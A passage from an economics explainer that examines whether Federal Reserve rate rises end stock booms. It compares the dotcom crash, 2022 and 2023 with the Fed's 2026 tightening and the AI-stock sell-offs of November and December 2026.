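| Jan 1999 – July 2000 | 1.90 | April 2001 | 0.1% |
| June 2004 – June 2006 | 4.25 | January 2008 | 3.8% |
| Oct 2015 – Jan 2019 | 2.25 | March 2020 | 10.1% |

Recessions followed eight of the eleven tightenings, which nearly fits Dornbusch's claim, but they began anywhere from 13 to 53 months after the first rate rise, and Blinder does not blame the Fed for three of them. He attributes the 1990 recession to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He doubts that higher rates caused the 2008 recession, which began a year and a half after the last rise, and thinks they cannot be blamed for the pandemic recession of 2020. Conversable Economist's *Hard and Soft Landings* (2023) would also attribute the 2001 recession to the collapse of the dotcom boom rather than to the Fed.

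Economists call it a soft landing when the Fed raises rates to fight inflation without causing a serious recession. Blinder (2023), in *Landings, Soft and Hard*, argued that the Fed's record was better than many economists believed. They counted only one soft landing in 60 years, in 1994–95. He calls a landing soft if GDP falls by less than 1%, or if no recession starts for at least a year after the tightening. Brookings' *What is a soft landing?* reports that he counts five. Three are the tightenings that no recession followed, and the other two would be those followed by small falls in GDP, after 1969 and 2000. Taken literally, though, the second condition would also include the tightenings that ended in 1989, 2006 and 2019, making eight. In his lecture a year earlier, Blinder had called seven of them "pretty soft".

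Other people count differently. The Cato Institute finds four soft landings and eight hard ones since the war, and Bordo and Levy also find that recessions were the more common result. They blame the Fed for acting too late and then having to catch up. The disagreements come partly from how "soft" is defined and partly from counting a recession against the Fed because it followed a tightening, without asking what caused it. In a much calmer column, *The Fed and a soft landing?*, McGeever (2023) cited Blinder to show that soft landings are less rare than people think.

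The size of the tightening seems to matter a lot. Recessions followed all four tightenings of more than five percentage points. Blinder blames the seven smaller ones for nothing worse than the 0.1% dip of 2001, which he calls a "recessionette". The most aggressive Fed official in June 2026 projected rises of 0.75 points by the end of the year, less than half the smallest tightening in the table.

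Dornbusch's word "murdered" implies intent, and there is some evidence for it. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (1989), Christina and David Romer used the historical record to find six postwar occasions when the Fed had in effect decided to cause a recession to reduce inflation. But the Fed makes such decisions when the economy is already in an unusual state, and an overheated economy might have gone into recession anyway. Leeper (1997) showed that earlier economic data could predict the Romers' episodes, and that the unpredictable part did not have the effects expected of monetary policy.

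Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, argues in Equitable Growth's *DeLong Smackdown Watch* that the Fed ended some expansions to fight inflation, while financial crises ended others. He puts the 1990 recession and the dotcom crash of 2000 among the financial crises. If he is right, the last recession that the Fed clearly caused began in 1981.

### The dotcom crash, 1999–2002

By 1999 the Fed was late in raising rates. Hetzel (2010), in *Boom and Bust*, explains that the Asian financial crisis had made it reluctant, because higher US rates would have strengthened the dollar and put more pressure on Asian currencies. Inflation was low, so the Fed had little reason to raise rates. It raised its rate from 4.75% to 5% on 30 June 1999, when the Nasdaq was at 2,686.

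The Nasdaq closed at a record 5,049 on 10 March 2000, after four rate rises had taken the policy rate to 5.75%. Unemployment was about 4%, which Blinder called abnormally low in an interview with Princeton's alumni magazine that winter. The Fed raised the rate twice more, in March and May, to 6.5%.

Changes in long-term yields don't easily explain the technology boom and crash either. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 5.8% in June 1999 to about 6.8% in January 2000, then slipped to 6.4% by the day of the Nasdaq's peak. If investors had treated that net rise of 0.6 points as permanent, a share with a duration of 25 should have lost about 13%, but the Nasdaq nearly doubled. Yields kept falling through the rest of 2000, which should have helped technology shares, yet the index ended the year at 2,471, less than half its peak.

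The Fed began cutting rates on 3 January 2001, and the Nasdaq jumped 14% that day to 2,617. By the end of the year the Fed had cut its policy rate to 1.75%. The index still fell to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, 78% below its peak, and did not regain its record until 2015. Rallies on rate cuts, like the ones Krugman noticed, were large by normal standards but did not last.

These companies had other problems. Many internet firms had never made a profit and were running out of money. Telecoms companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed, and other businesses had bought computers early for fear that their old ones would fail on 1 January 2000. Lower expected profits, unlike higher rates, explain why shares kept dropping while interest rates fell.

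Higher rates could still have helped to start the fall. Eight months is a normal delay for monetary policy, and higher rates are dangerous for a company that needs new investors every year. But the Fed's rate rises explain little of the crash's size. DeLong (2016), in *Did Macroeconomic Policy Play a Different Role in the (Post-2009) Recovery?*, puts the losses on dotcom shares at $4 trillion. Blinder points out that the recession that followed was so mild that it doesn't show up in annual GDP figures.

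### The fall of 2022

The 2022 episode is much better evidence for McGeever. The Fed had kept its rate near zero since the start of the pandemic. Romer and Romer (2026) judge in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* that its policy over those two years went from sensible and highly effective to more questionable. When the Fed finally acted against high inflation, it raised the rate quickly, from 0%–0.25% in March 2022 to 4.25%–4.50% in December.

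The Nasdaq fell 33% in 2022, to 10,466, but its decline began four months before the Fed first raised rates. The index peaked at 16,057 on 19 November 2021 and was already down 16% when the Fed acted on 16 March 2022. Fed officials had begun to signal higher rates late in 2021, so investors had time to react in advance.

Long-term yields rose sharply this time. The ten-year yield went from 1.5% at the end of 2021 to 3.9% a year later, and the yield after inflation rose even more, from about minus 1% to 1.6%. If expected growth doesn't change, a permanent increase of 2.4 points in the discount rate lowers the price of a share with a duration of 25 by about 37%. Interest rates could therefore account for the whole loss, but they fall far short of explaining the losses on 5 June 2026 or in the dotcom crash.

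That doesn't prove the rate rises brought down technology shares. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and demand for online services was falling after the pandemic, which hurt the profits of several large technology companies. Some investors must also have doubted that yields would stay so high for ever. Still, this is the best candidate for an example of the Fed bringing down technology shares.

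The rate rises that began in 2022 are a poor example of the Fed ending an expansion. The Fed eventually raised rates by more than five percentage points, but no recession followed. Technology investors had a terrible year, so the episode fits McGeever's version of Dornbusch's saying but not the original.

### The AI rally of 2023

The AI rally started while the Fed was still raising rates. On 3 May 2023 the Fed raised its target range to 5.00% to 5.25%. Three weeks later, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, more than 50% above what analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% in a day. The Fed raised rates once more in July, to a range of 5.25% to 5.50%. The Nasdaq ended the year at 15,011, up 43%.

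This shows that technology shares can rally when rates are high and rising, contrary to the simplest form of the warning. Expected profits can grow quickly enough to outweigh the effect of higher rates. But the rally also started from low prices, as the Nasdaq was recovering from its 2022 losses and finished 2023 still below its 2021 peak. Inflation was falling, and after several US banks failed in March, investors expected the Fed to start cutting rates before long.

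The ten-year yield is another reason. It began 2023 at 3.9% and was slightly lower in mid-July, although the policy rate had risen by three quarters of a point. Then it climbed to almost 5% in October. The Nasdaq fell 12% between 19 July and 26 October, and recovered when the yield dropped back to 3.9% by the end of the year. The Fed raised its rate only once in those months, by a quarter point in July, and nearly everyone expected it. Technology shares followed the long-term yield more closely than the policy rate, as the present-value arithmetic implies they should.

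The table puts the three episodes together. For 2021 onwards, the policy rate is the top of the Fed's range.

| Period | Policy rate | Ten-year yield | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1999 to 10 March 2000 | 4.75% to 5.75% | 5.8% to 6.4% | +88% |
| 10 March 2000 to 9 October 2002 | 5.75% to 1.75%, after a peak of 6.5% | 6.4% to 3.6% | −78% |
| 19 November 2021 to 16 March 2022 | 0.25% to 0.50% | 1.5% to 2.2% | −16% |
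| 16 March to 30 December 2022 | 0.50% to 4.50% | 2.2% to 3.9% | −22% |
| 30 December 2022 to 29 December 2023 | 4.50% to 5.50% | 3.9% to 3.9% | +43% |

The 2022 episode was the only one in which shares fell as rates rose. It was also the only one in which yields started near their historical lows, with the inflation-adjusted ten-year yield below zero. In June 2026 that yield was already about 2.2%, and traders expected one quarter-point rise, compared with the equivalent of seventeen in 2022.

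### Do higher rates deflate bubbles?

Central bankers have long argued over whether to raise rates to deflate a bubble. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed during the dotcom boom, said in 2002 that only a rise sharp enough to cause a significant downturn would have deflated that one. He had a reputation to defend, but the Nasdaq's 88% gain despite four rate rises supports his claim.

Jordi Galí and Luca Gambetti went further in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles* (2015), arguing that higher rates might make a bubble grow. They divide a share price into the present value of future profits and a bubble, which is whatever people pay on top because they expect to sell at a higher price later. A bubble pays no dividends, so its owners can earn a return only if it grows. If investors require a return of r and the bubble is worth B today, they will hold it only if

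expected bubble next year = B × (1 + r)

Suppose a share costs $100, of which $50 is bubble. At a required return of 5%, investors must expect the bubble to reach about $81 in ten years. At 6%, they must expect about $90. A higher required return lowers the part of the price that rests on profits, but the bubble has to grow faster. If the bubble is large enough, the share price could fall at first and later end up higher than it would have been at 5%.

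This argument is incomplete because the equation fixes how fast the bubble grows but not what happens to B on the day rates go up. If a rate rise frightens investors, B could shrink at once or disappear. The theory also assumes that people compare returns sensibly before buying into a bubble, but investors bid up Marvell by a third because Jensen Huang had praised it.

Galí and Gambetti used about half a century of US data and a statistical model that allowed the effect of monetary policy to change over time. They found long periods in which share prices kept rising after an unexpected tightening. To identify unexpected tightenings, they assumed that the Fed does not react to share prices within the same quarter, and the result depends on that assumption. If the Fed does react, some of the rate rises they counted as unexpected were responses to a stock market boom, and the boom would wrongly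 appear to be an effect of the rises.

Studies of single Fed announcements avoid most of this problem, and they find that shares fall. But those studies cover only hours or days, and a bubble can inflate for years. Nobody has a clean test over the longer period, so the evidence that the Fed can reliably deflate a bubble is weaker than the popularity of that belief suggests.

A boom can also collapse without the Fed. In a 2018 passage quoted in MishTalk's *BIS Fears Bulge of BBB Debt and Financial Cycle Default Waves*, economists at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that financial booms gone wrong had triggered more downturns since the early 1980s than monetary tightening to control inflation had. In such a boom, easy credit pushes up asset prices, which makes further credit easier to get, until investors begin to doubt the prices. Route Fifty's *Worried About the Next Recession?*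 (2018) quotes the bank's Claudio Borio saying a downturn could come "even if inflation did not raise its ugly head".

### Why a few crashes cannot establish a rule

The Fed raises rates so often that looking back from a crash nearly always turns up a rate rise, and people who say the Fed ends booms usually reason this way. In Blinder's table, the Fed was tightening for about 240 of the 640 months between September 1965 and January 2019. Adding the year after each tightening brings the total to about 350 months, or 54%. A crash on a random date would therefore have a better than even chance of coming during a tightening or in the year after it. If rates had no effect, three unrelated crashes would all fit the pattern about one time in six (0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.16).

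The true odds of a coincidence are higher, because the Fed tends to raise rates late in a boom, when unemployment is low and prices are rising. If a boom was about to collapse for other reasons, the Fed would usually have raised rates a few times already. Ruchir Sharma may be right that the Fed was raising rates before every earlier bubble burst, but that is weak evidence that the rate rises caused the collapses.

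A fair test has to start with the rate rises, including those that people have forgotten because nothing terrible followed. Between February 1994 and February 1995 the Fed raised its rate seven times, from 3% to 6%. The Nasdaq lost only 3% in 1994 and gained 40% in 1995, and the boom lasted about four more years. An investor who sold technology shares because of the 1994 rises would have missed nearly the whole dotcom boom. That episode bears on Austan Goolsbee's question, reported by Axios, about whether 2026 resembled 1995 or 1999. Between 2004 and 2006 the Fed raised its rate 17 times, and the Nasdaq finished slightly higher.

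Some of the forgotten cases support McGeever's argument. The Nasdaq fell 24% between late August and Christmas Eve of 2018, near the end of three years of gradual rate rises. Borio thought that October's losses had "all the hallmarks of a snapback in bond yields", though a mild one (Borio and Shin, 2018, *BIS Quarterly Review, December 2018*). The Fed then stopped raising rates, and by April 2019 the Nasdaq had returned to a record high. The Fed has tightened five times since 1994. Technology shares crashed around the 1999–2000 and 2022 rises, fell sharply but briefly in 2018, and came through 1994–95 and 2004–06 largely unharmed. Five cases with very different starting valuations are too few to establish a dependable rule.

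In April 2022 Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, pointed out that whenever US inflation had been above 4% with unemployment below 5%, a recession had followed within two years. Brookings quotes him along with the widespread predictions of a recession in 2023. The pattern had held every time, but it was based on a small number of postwar recessions, and no recession followed in the next two years. The United States met his conditions again in May 2026, with inflation at 4.2% and unemployment at 4.3%.

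## What happened to rates and AI stocks after June?

The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter point in September 2026, its only increase between June and early December, and the Nasdaq set a record less than three weeks later. AI shares then fell steeply in November and again on 4 December. Investors were worried about rates by then, but on the worst days most of the news was about elections, Nvidia and whether AI would earn enough.

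### The late June sell-off and Lagarias's reply

Shares initially rose after Warsh's first meeting on 17 June. At the start of the following week, large US companies lost 2% of their value and the Nasdaq fell 3.3%, according to Lagarias, and the selling centred on AI shares. Warsh had called tolerating inflation above 2% a "fatal policy error", and markets were now pricing in nearly two rate rises in 2026.

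The delay makes it doubtful that the Fed was the main cause. Nagel and Xu found that share prices reflect most of the effect of a Fed announcement within half an hour, and the two-year yield had already jumped by 15 basis points on the day of the meeting. They estimated that the S&P 500 falls by 1.7% for each quarter-point rise in the one-year yield. At that rate, a 15-basis-point rise should have lowered the index by about 1% on 17 June.

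Lagarias told the worried investors that the Fed was not "the only game in town". He pointed to the rise in shares since 2022, the modest debts of US companies and the "Fed put", which is traders' name for their belief that the Fed will step in if markets collapse. (A put is an option that pays out when prices fall.) Since the 2008 crisis the Fed had reassured investors with long statements and hints about future policy. Lagarias thought Warsh's silence made the promise to step in less explicit but did not withdraw it, and that this promise mattered more to markets than the level of interest rates. But he conceded that nobody had yet tested a "Warsh put".

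He was more concerned about some borrowing by investors. Loans to buy shares had reached a record 4.1% of GDP, though they were under 2% of the market's value. Some funds held Treasuries worth 18 to 20 times their own money, in trades that profit from small price gaps between bonds and futures. At 20 times, a 5% loss on the position wipes out the fund's stake. If such funds had to sell quickly, Treasury yields could jump without any decision by the Fed.

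Lagarias also warned that the Fed could overestimate its power. If a trade war or a shipping crisis kept prices high, tighter policy might stifle growth without bringing inflation down.

### The Fed's decisions from July to October

| Date | Target range after the meeting | Vote | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 3.50%–3.75% | 12–0 | – |
| 29 July | 3.50%–3.75% | 9–3 | A quarter-point rise |
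| 16 September | 3.75%–4.00% | 12–0 | – |
| 28 October | 3.75%–4.00% | 10–2 | A quarter-point rise |

In July, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan voted to raise the Fed's target range by a quarter point (Federal Reserve, 2026). Apart from the votes, the July statement differed from June's by only a few words about bank reserves (Derivative Path, 2026), so it gave investors little other new information.

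Hartnett had advised taking profits until that meeting, and investors who followed him missed very little. The S&P 500 fell slightly between the June and July meetings, and AI infrastructure shares stopped rising, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes (2026). Lenders also raised the extra yield they required from hyperscalers relative to other companies with good credit ratings. A general tightening of credit would have raised borrowing costs for all of those companies, so lenders seem to have become warier of AI borrowers in particular.

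Warsh suggested at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in late August that rates might have to rise. He pointed out that 54% of the 199 components of the PCE price index had risen by more than 3% in a year. Oil and tariffs alone could hardly explain such widespread increases. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that consumer prices rose 0.4% in August, four times as fast as in July.

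The committee raised the range to 3.75%–4.00% on 16 September, its first increase since 2023. Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the decision put Warsh at odds with President Trump, who had chosen him in the hope of lower rates and had threatened to halt much of the country's trade if the Fed did not cut them. Irwin suggests that defying the president could help hold down long-term borrowing costs, because lenders would trust the Fed more to control inflation. If so, the rate increase could even help companies whose profits are expected far in the future.

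The day before the rate rise, futures prices implied a 93% chance of it. The surprise was 7% of a quarter point, or less than two basis points. By Bernanke and Kuttner's estimate, that should have lowered US shares by less than 0.1%. Treasuries hardly moved at first, and shares rallied the next day. The rally doesn't show that higher rates are harmless, because investors had already priced in nearly all of the rise.

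The new projections contained more news than the decision. Twelve of the 18 officials who submitted projections expected one more rise in 2026, and another four expected two. The median projection for the rate at the end of 2027 rose from 3.6% in June to 4.1%, so the typical official no longer expected the Fed to reverse its rate rises within a year. But a rate half a point higher for two years lowers the value of distant profits by only about 0.9%. Officials had also barely changed their estimates of the long-run rate, and seven still put it at about 3%.

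The committee voted 10–2 on 28 October to leave rates unchanged, according to *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026). Hammack dissented again, this time with Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump was trying to dismiss, while Kashkari and Logan voted with the majority. The committee now described economic growth as "strong" instead of "solid", and that morning traders saw an 86% chance of a rate rise in December, according to *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026).

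The minutes of that meeting, published on 18 November, were tougher than the decision. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed minutes* that nearly all officials expected to raise rates by a quarter point in December, and two suggested considering half a point. A "vast majority" worried that inflation could persist even if petrol kept getting cheaper and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded. That worry weakens Dudley's argument that a slump in AI would let the Fed cut rates.

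Fed officials disagreed about how fast to raise rates. Governor Christopher Waller noted that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over three months and called for "more aggressive actions". John Williams saw no need for anything dramatic. Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed, who had no vote in 2026, thought the economy would probably need several increases before the spring of 2027.

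### The October record and the fall of 5 November

The Nasdaq closed at a record of roughly 27,600 on 6 October, about 7% above its close on 5 June, even though the Fed had done what investors feared in June. The S&P 500 and Nvidia peaked on the same day.

The Nasdaq soon began to fall, dropping more than 500 points on five days between mid-October and 5 November. The last drop, of 5.5%, was its largest in percentage terms since April 2025 and left the index at 24,315, nearly 12% below its record. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, the SOX fell 12% and the chipmaker AMD fell 17%.

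The main trigger was the midterm elections. Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships, and investors feared that the new governors would pause data centre construction. On 4 November the broad market had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*), but data centre shares were already falling. A sudden fear of higher interest rates would not normally hit those shares first while the rest of the market soared.

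UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data centre capacity due to open in 2028 at risk. A one-year disruption on that scale would not justify the day's 12% fall in chip shares. A chipmaker whose shares cost 35 times its annual profit would lose about 1% of its value if 30% of one year's profit disappeared. Investors must have feared a longer slowdown, begun to doubt the profits for other reasons, or demanded a higher risk premium.

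Reuters reported that higher rates and tighter financial conditions had already limited how much smaller AI firms could raise. Worries about financing for "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips, had persisted since rates climbed late in the summer. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value since 6 October.

The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave gives an idea of how worried lenders were. On 5 November a five-year credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay, cost a record 1,267.9 basis points a year. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt therefore cost about $1.27 million annually. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the seller of the contract stands to lose 60%, and the price implies

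yearly chance of default = 12.7% / 60% = about 21%

The true expected chance was probably lower, because sellers of such insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk. Even so, a price like that mostly reflects doubts about the borrower, since the whole spread is about 50 times the Fed's September increase.

### The week to 20 November

The worst week came two weeks later. On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.70% to 6,910.39 and the Nasdaq fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, according to *November Nightmare on Wall Street* (Mazzola, 2026), a market note from the broker Charles Schwab. The Associated Press, in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026), and Xinhua, in *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), reported the same closing figures.

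It was the worst week for US shares since April 2025. The S&P 500 had fallen for seven days in a row. The Nasdaq was lower than at the start of the year and about 18% below its October record, close to a bear market, which Lagarias had doubted a tougher Fed could cause.

Several pieces of bad news could explain the fall in AI stocks. Nvidia fell about 14% on Friday, despite strong earnings that week, after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounts. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left suddenly earlier in the month. AMD faced questions about links to blacklisted Chinese firms. Anthropic went public on Thursday at $83 a share, reached $115.10, and closed on Friday at $88.30. Mazzola also lists the elections, doubts about the financing of the AI buildout, signs that AI spending was moderating, and increasingly tough comments from Fed officials.

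Expected rate rises were therefore one of the reported causes. Kevin Gordon, head of macro research at Schwab's research centre, said that shares faced slower growth if AI spending declined, as well as a Fed that had to fight stubborn inflation. But investors already largely expected a December rise. Its odds had gone from 86% on 28 October to 92% on 20 November, which adds only 1.5 basis points to the expected rate. The possibility of further increases was newer, and futures now imply a more than 80% chance of two or more by June 2027.

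The ten-year yield fell from 5.04% on Thursday to 4.93% on Friday, when a sell-off caused by rates should have come with rising yields. If investors had treated that decline as permanent, a share with a duration of 25 should have gained nearly 3%. Instead the SOX lost 10.7%, so worse profit forecasts, a higher risk premium or forced selling must have outweighed the benefit of lower yields.

Yields fell partly because frightened investors bought government bonds for safety. Troise and Veiga report that most shares outside technology rose that day, and the housebuilder Lennar, which depends on affordable mortgages, gained 1%. These gains give little support to another possible explanation for the fall in yields, that investors feared the Fed would cause a recession.

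Mazzola calls the selling broad-based, and Xinhua reports that ten of the eleven S&P 500 sectors fell. Both can be right, because large companies dominate a sector's index, and the index can fall even when most companies in the sector gain. Big banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup lost 3% to 4%.

Gold fell 4.4%. Lower yields and fear usually raise its price, so some investors were probably selling whatever they could to raise cash or cover losses.

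The week was also an early test of the Warsh put, and it gave investors no reassurance. On Wednesday, after several days of falling shares, Waller was still publicly arguing for a half-point rate increase. That doesn't settle whether the put exists, because a fall of about 10% in the S&P 500 is much smaller than the collapses in which the Fed has stepped in before.

### The rebound and the fall of 4 December

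AI shares then recovered some of their losses. By 3 December the Nasdaq had risen 9.5% from its close on 20 November, and the S&P 500 7.2%. The ten-year yield also rose, from 4.93% to 5.08%. Higher yields should have held shares back, so investors must have become more hopeful about profits or more willing to take risks.

The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.37% to 24,186.78 and the S&P 500 fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late. Huang, who had been reinstated as chief executive, had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before about Nvidia chips that ended up in China. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) lists the delayed filing first among the causes.

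The news about OpenAI probably matters more for the AI boom as a whole. The company ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. In June McGeever had put OpenAI's revenue at barely more than $20 billion a year, so sales had more than doubled since. But investors had paid prices that assumed growth would continue. In the constant-growth formula, a pause like this lowers g, which can reduce the share prices of OpenAI's suppliers even if r stays the same. Shares of Oracle, which has built heavily for AI customers, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

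The government also published a jobs report that morning, and unlike the report on 5 June, it was weaker than expected. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, while economists had expected a gain of 85,000. The ten-year yield fell from 5.07% just before the report to 5.01% during the day, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Traders went from expecting three quarter-point rate rises in 2027 to expecting two.

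AI shares fell on 4 December even though weak jobs figures had pushed yields down. On 5 June, they had fallen after strong figures pushed yields up. If interest rates had been investors' main concern, AI shares should have risen on the December report. The report may have done some harm by raising doubts about the economy, but those doubts can't explain the pattern of the losses, since more S&P 500 companies rose than fell and two housebuilders gained 1% to 2% on hopes of cheaper mortgages. Unemployment even fell to 4.0%, though mostly because people had left the workforce.

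The fall in yields on 4 December is in one way clearer evidence than the fall on 20 November. The November fall was partly a result of the sell-off itself, as investors moved money out of shares. Much of the December fall followed the jobs report, a separate event. AI shares fell despite this good news about rates, which suggests that investors were cutting their forecasts of AI profits or had become less willing to bet on them.

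### 5 June and 4 December compared

Market moves on single days are a poor test of pressure that builds slowly. Between 5 June and 4 December, interest rates rose considerably and technology shares ended lower.

| | 5 June | 4 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's target range | 3.50%–3.75% | 3.75%–4.00% | +0.25 points |
| Two-year yield | 4.16% | 4.80% | +0.64 points |
| Ten-year yield | 4.54% | 5.02% | +0.48 points |
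| Brent crude, per barrel | $93.09 | $91.63 | −1.6% |
| S&P 500 | 7,383.74 | 7,297.07 | −1.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 25,709.43 | 24,186.78 | −5.9% |

Oil cost about the same on both dates, although it had swung widely in between. The war can therefore explain the half-point rise in yields only if price rises had spread to other goods. Investors now expected the Fed to go further than it had, and they may also have wanted a larger term premium.

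If investors treated the 0.48-point rise in yields as permanent and changed no other assumptions, a share with a duration of 25 would lose about 11% of its value. The rise in yields on 5 June was far too small to explain that day's fall in chip shares, but the rise over the six months could account for more than the Nasdaq's entire loss.

The loss is also larger than it looks. Shareholders who require 8% a year expect to earn about 4% in half a year, mostly from rising prices, so even a flat index falls short of what they expect. And the comparison starts from the close on 5 June, after the Nasdaq had already dropped 4.2%. Between the close on 4 June and 4 December, it fell almost 10%.

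As yields climbed, the index first gained about 7%, reaching its record less than three weeks after the Fed's only rate rise, and then lost 18% in under seven weeks. Two of its sharpest falls came on days when yields declined, and its best stretch of late autumn came while yields were rising. A slow increase in the discount rate could have left shares more fragile and made financing harder for weaker companies, but it doesn't explain when the shares fell.

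Higher rates alone don't easily explain why the S&P 500 lost only 1.2%. Higher expected profits outside AI, or a lower risk premium, must have offset most of the effect of higher yields. A stronger economy would do both, and it would also raise yields. Unemployment had fallen from 4.3% to 4.0% since May, and the Fed had upgraded its description of growth in October. If much of the rise in yields came from a stronger economy, the 11% figure overstates how much higher rates hurt companies that benefit from that strength. It overstates the effect less for an AI company whose customers had begun to spend more cautiously.

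### The meeting of 8–9 December

After the weak jobs report, futures still implied about a 95% chance that the Fed would raise its range to 4.00%–4.25% at its 8–9 December meeting. AP reports that traders lowered the already slight probability they gave to a half-point increase. Chris Zaccarelli, chief investment officer at Northlight Asset Management, hoped the Fed would slow down afterwards, perhaps by skipping a meeting or two or raising rates once a quarter.

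At those odds, a quarter-point rise would leave rates only about one basis point higher than investors expected, and should hardly move share prices by itself. If the Fed waited, rates would be almost a quarter point lower than expected. On Bernanke and Kuttner's figures, that would lift US shares by about 1%, unless investors concluded that the Fed had seen something alarming in the economy.

Warsh's refusal to give guidance makes the Fed's next steps harder for investors to predict. Waller had argued that this lack of guidance was a reason to raise rates by half a point. If investors can't tell whether a quarter-point rise in December will lead to another in January, they won't push up market rates in advance, and the Fed has to raise its own rate by more.

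Fed officials will also publish their quarterly interest rate forecasts, known as the dot plot, at the same meeting. On 4 December, futures implied one rise in December and two in 2027, which would take the policy rate to about 4.6%. In September, the median official expected 4.1% at the end of 2027. If the new median matches the futures, AI shareholders will learn little. A median well above 4.6% would surprise investors about the path of rates over the next several years, and shares have usually reacted more to such news than to the timing of a single rise.
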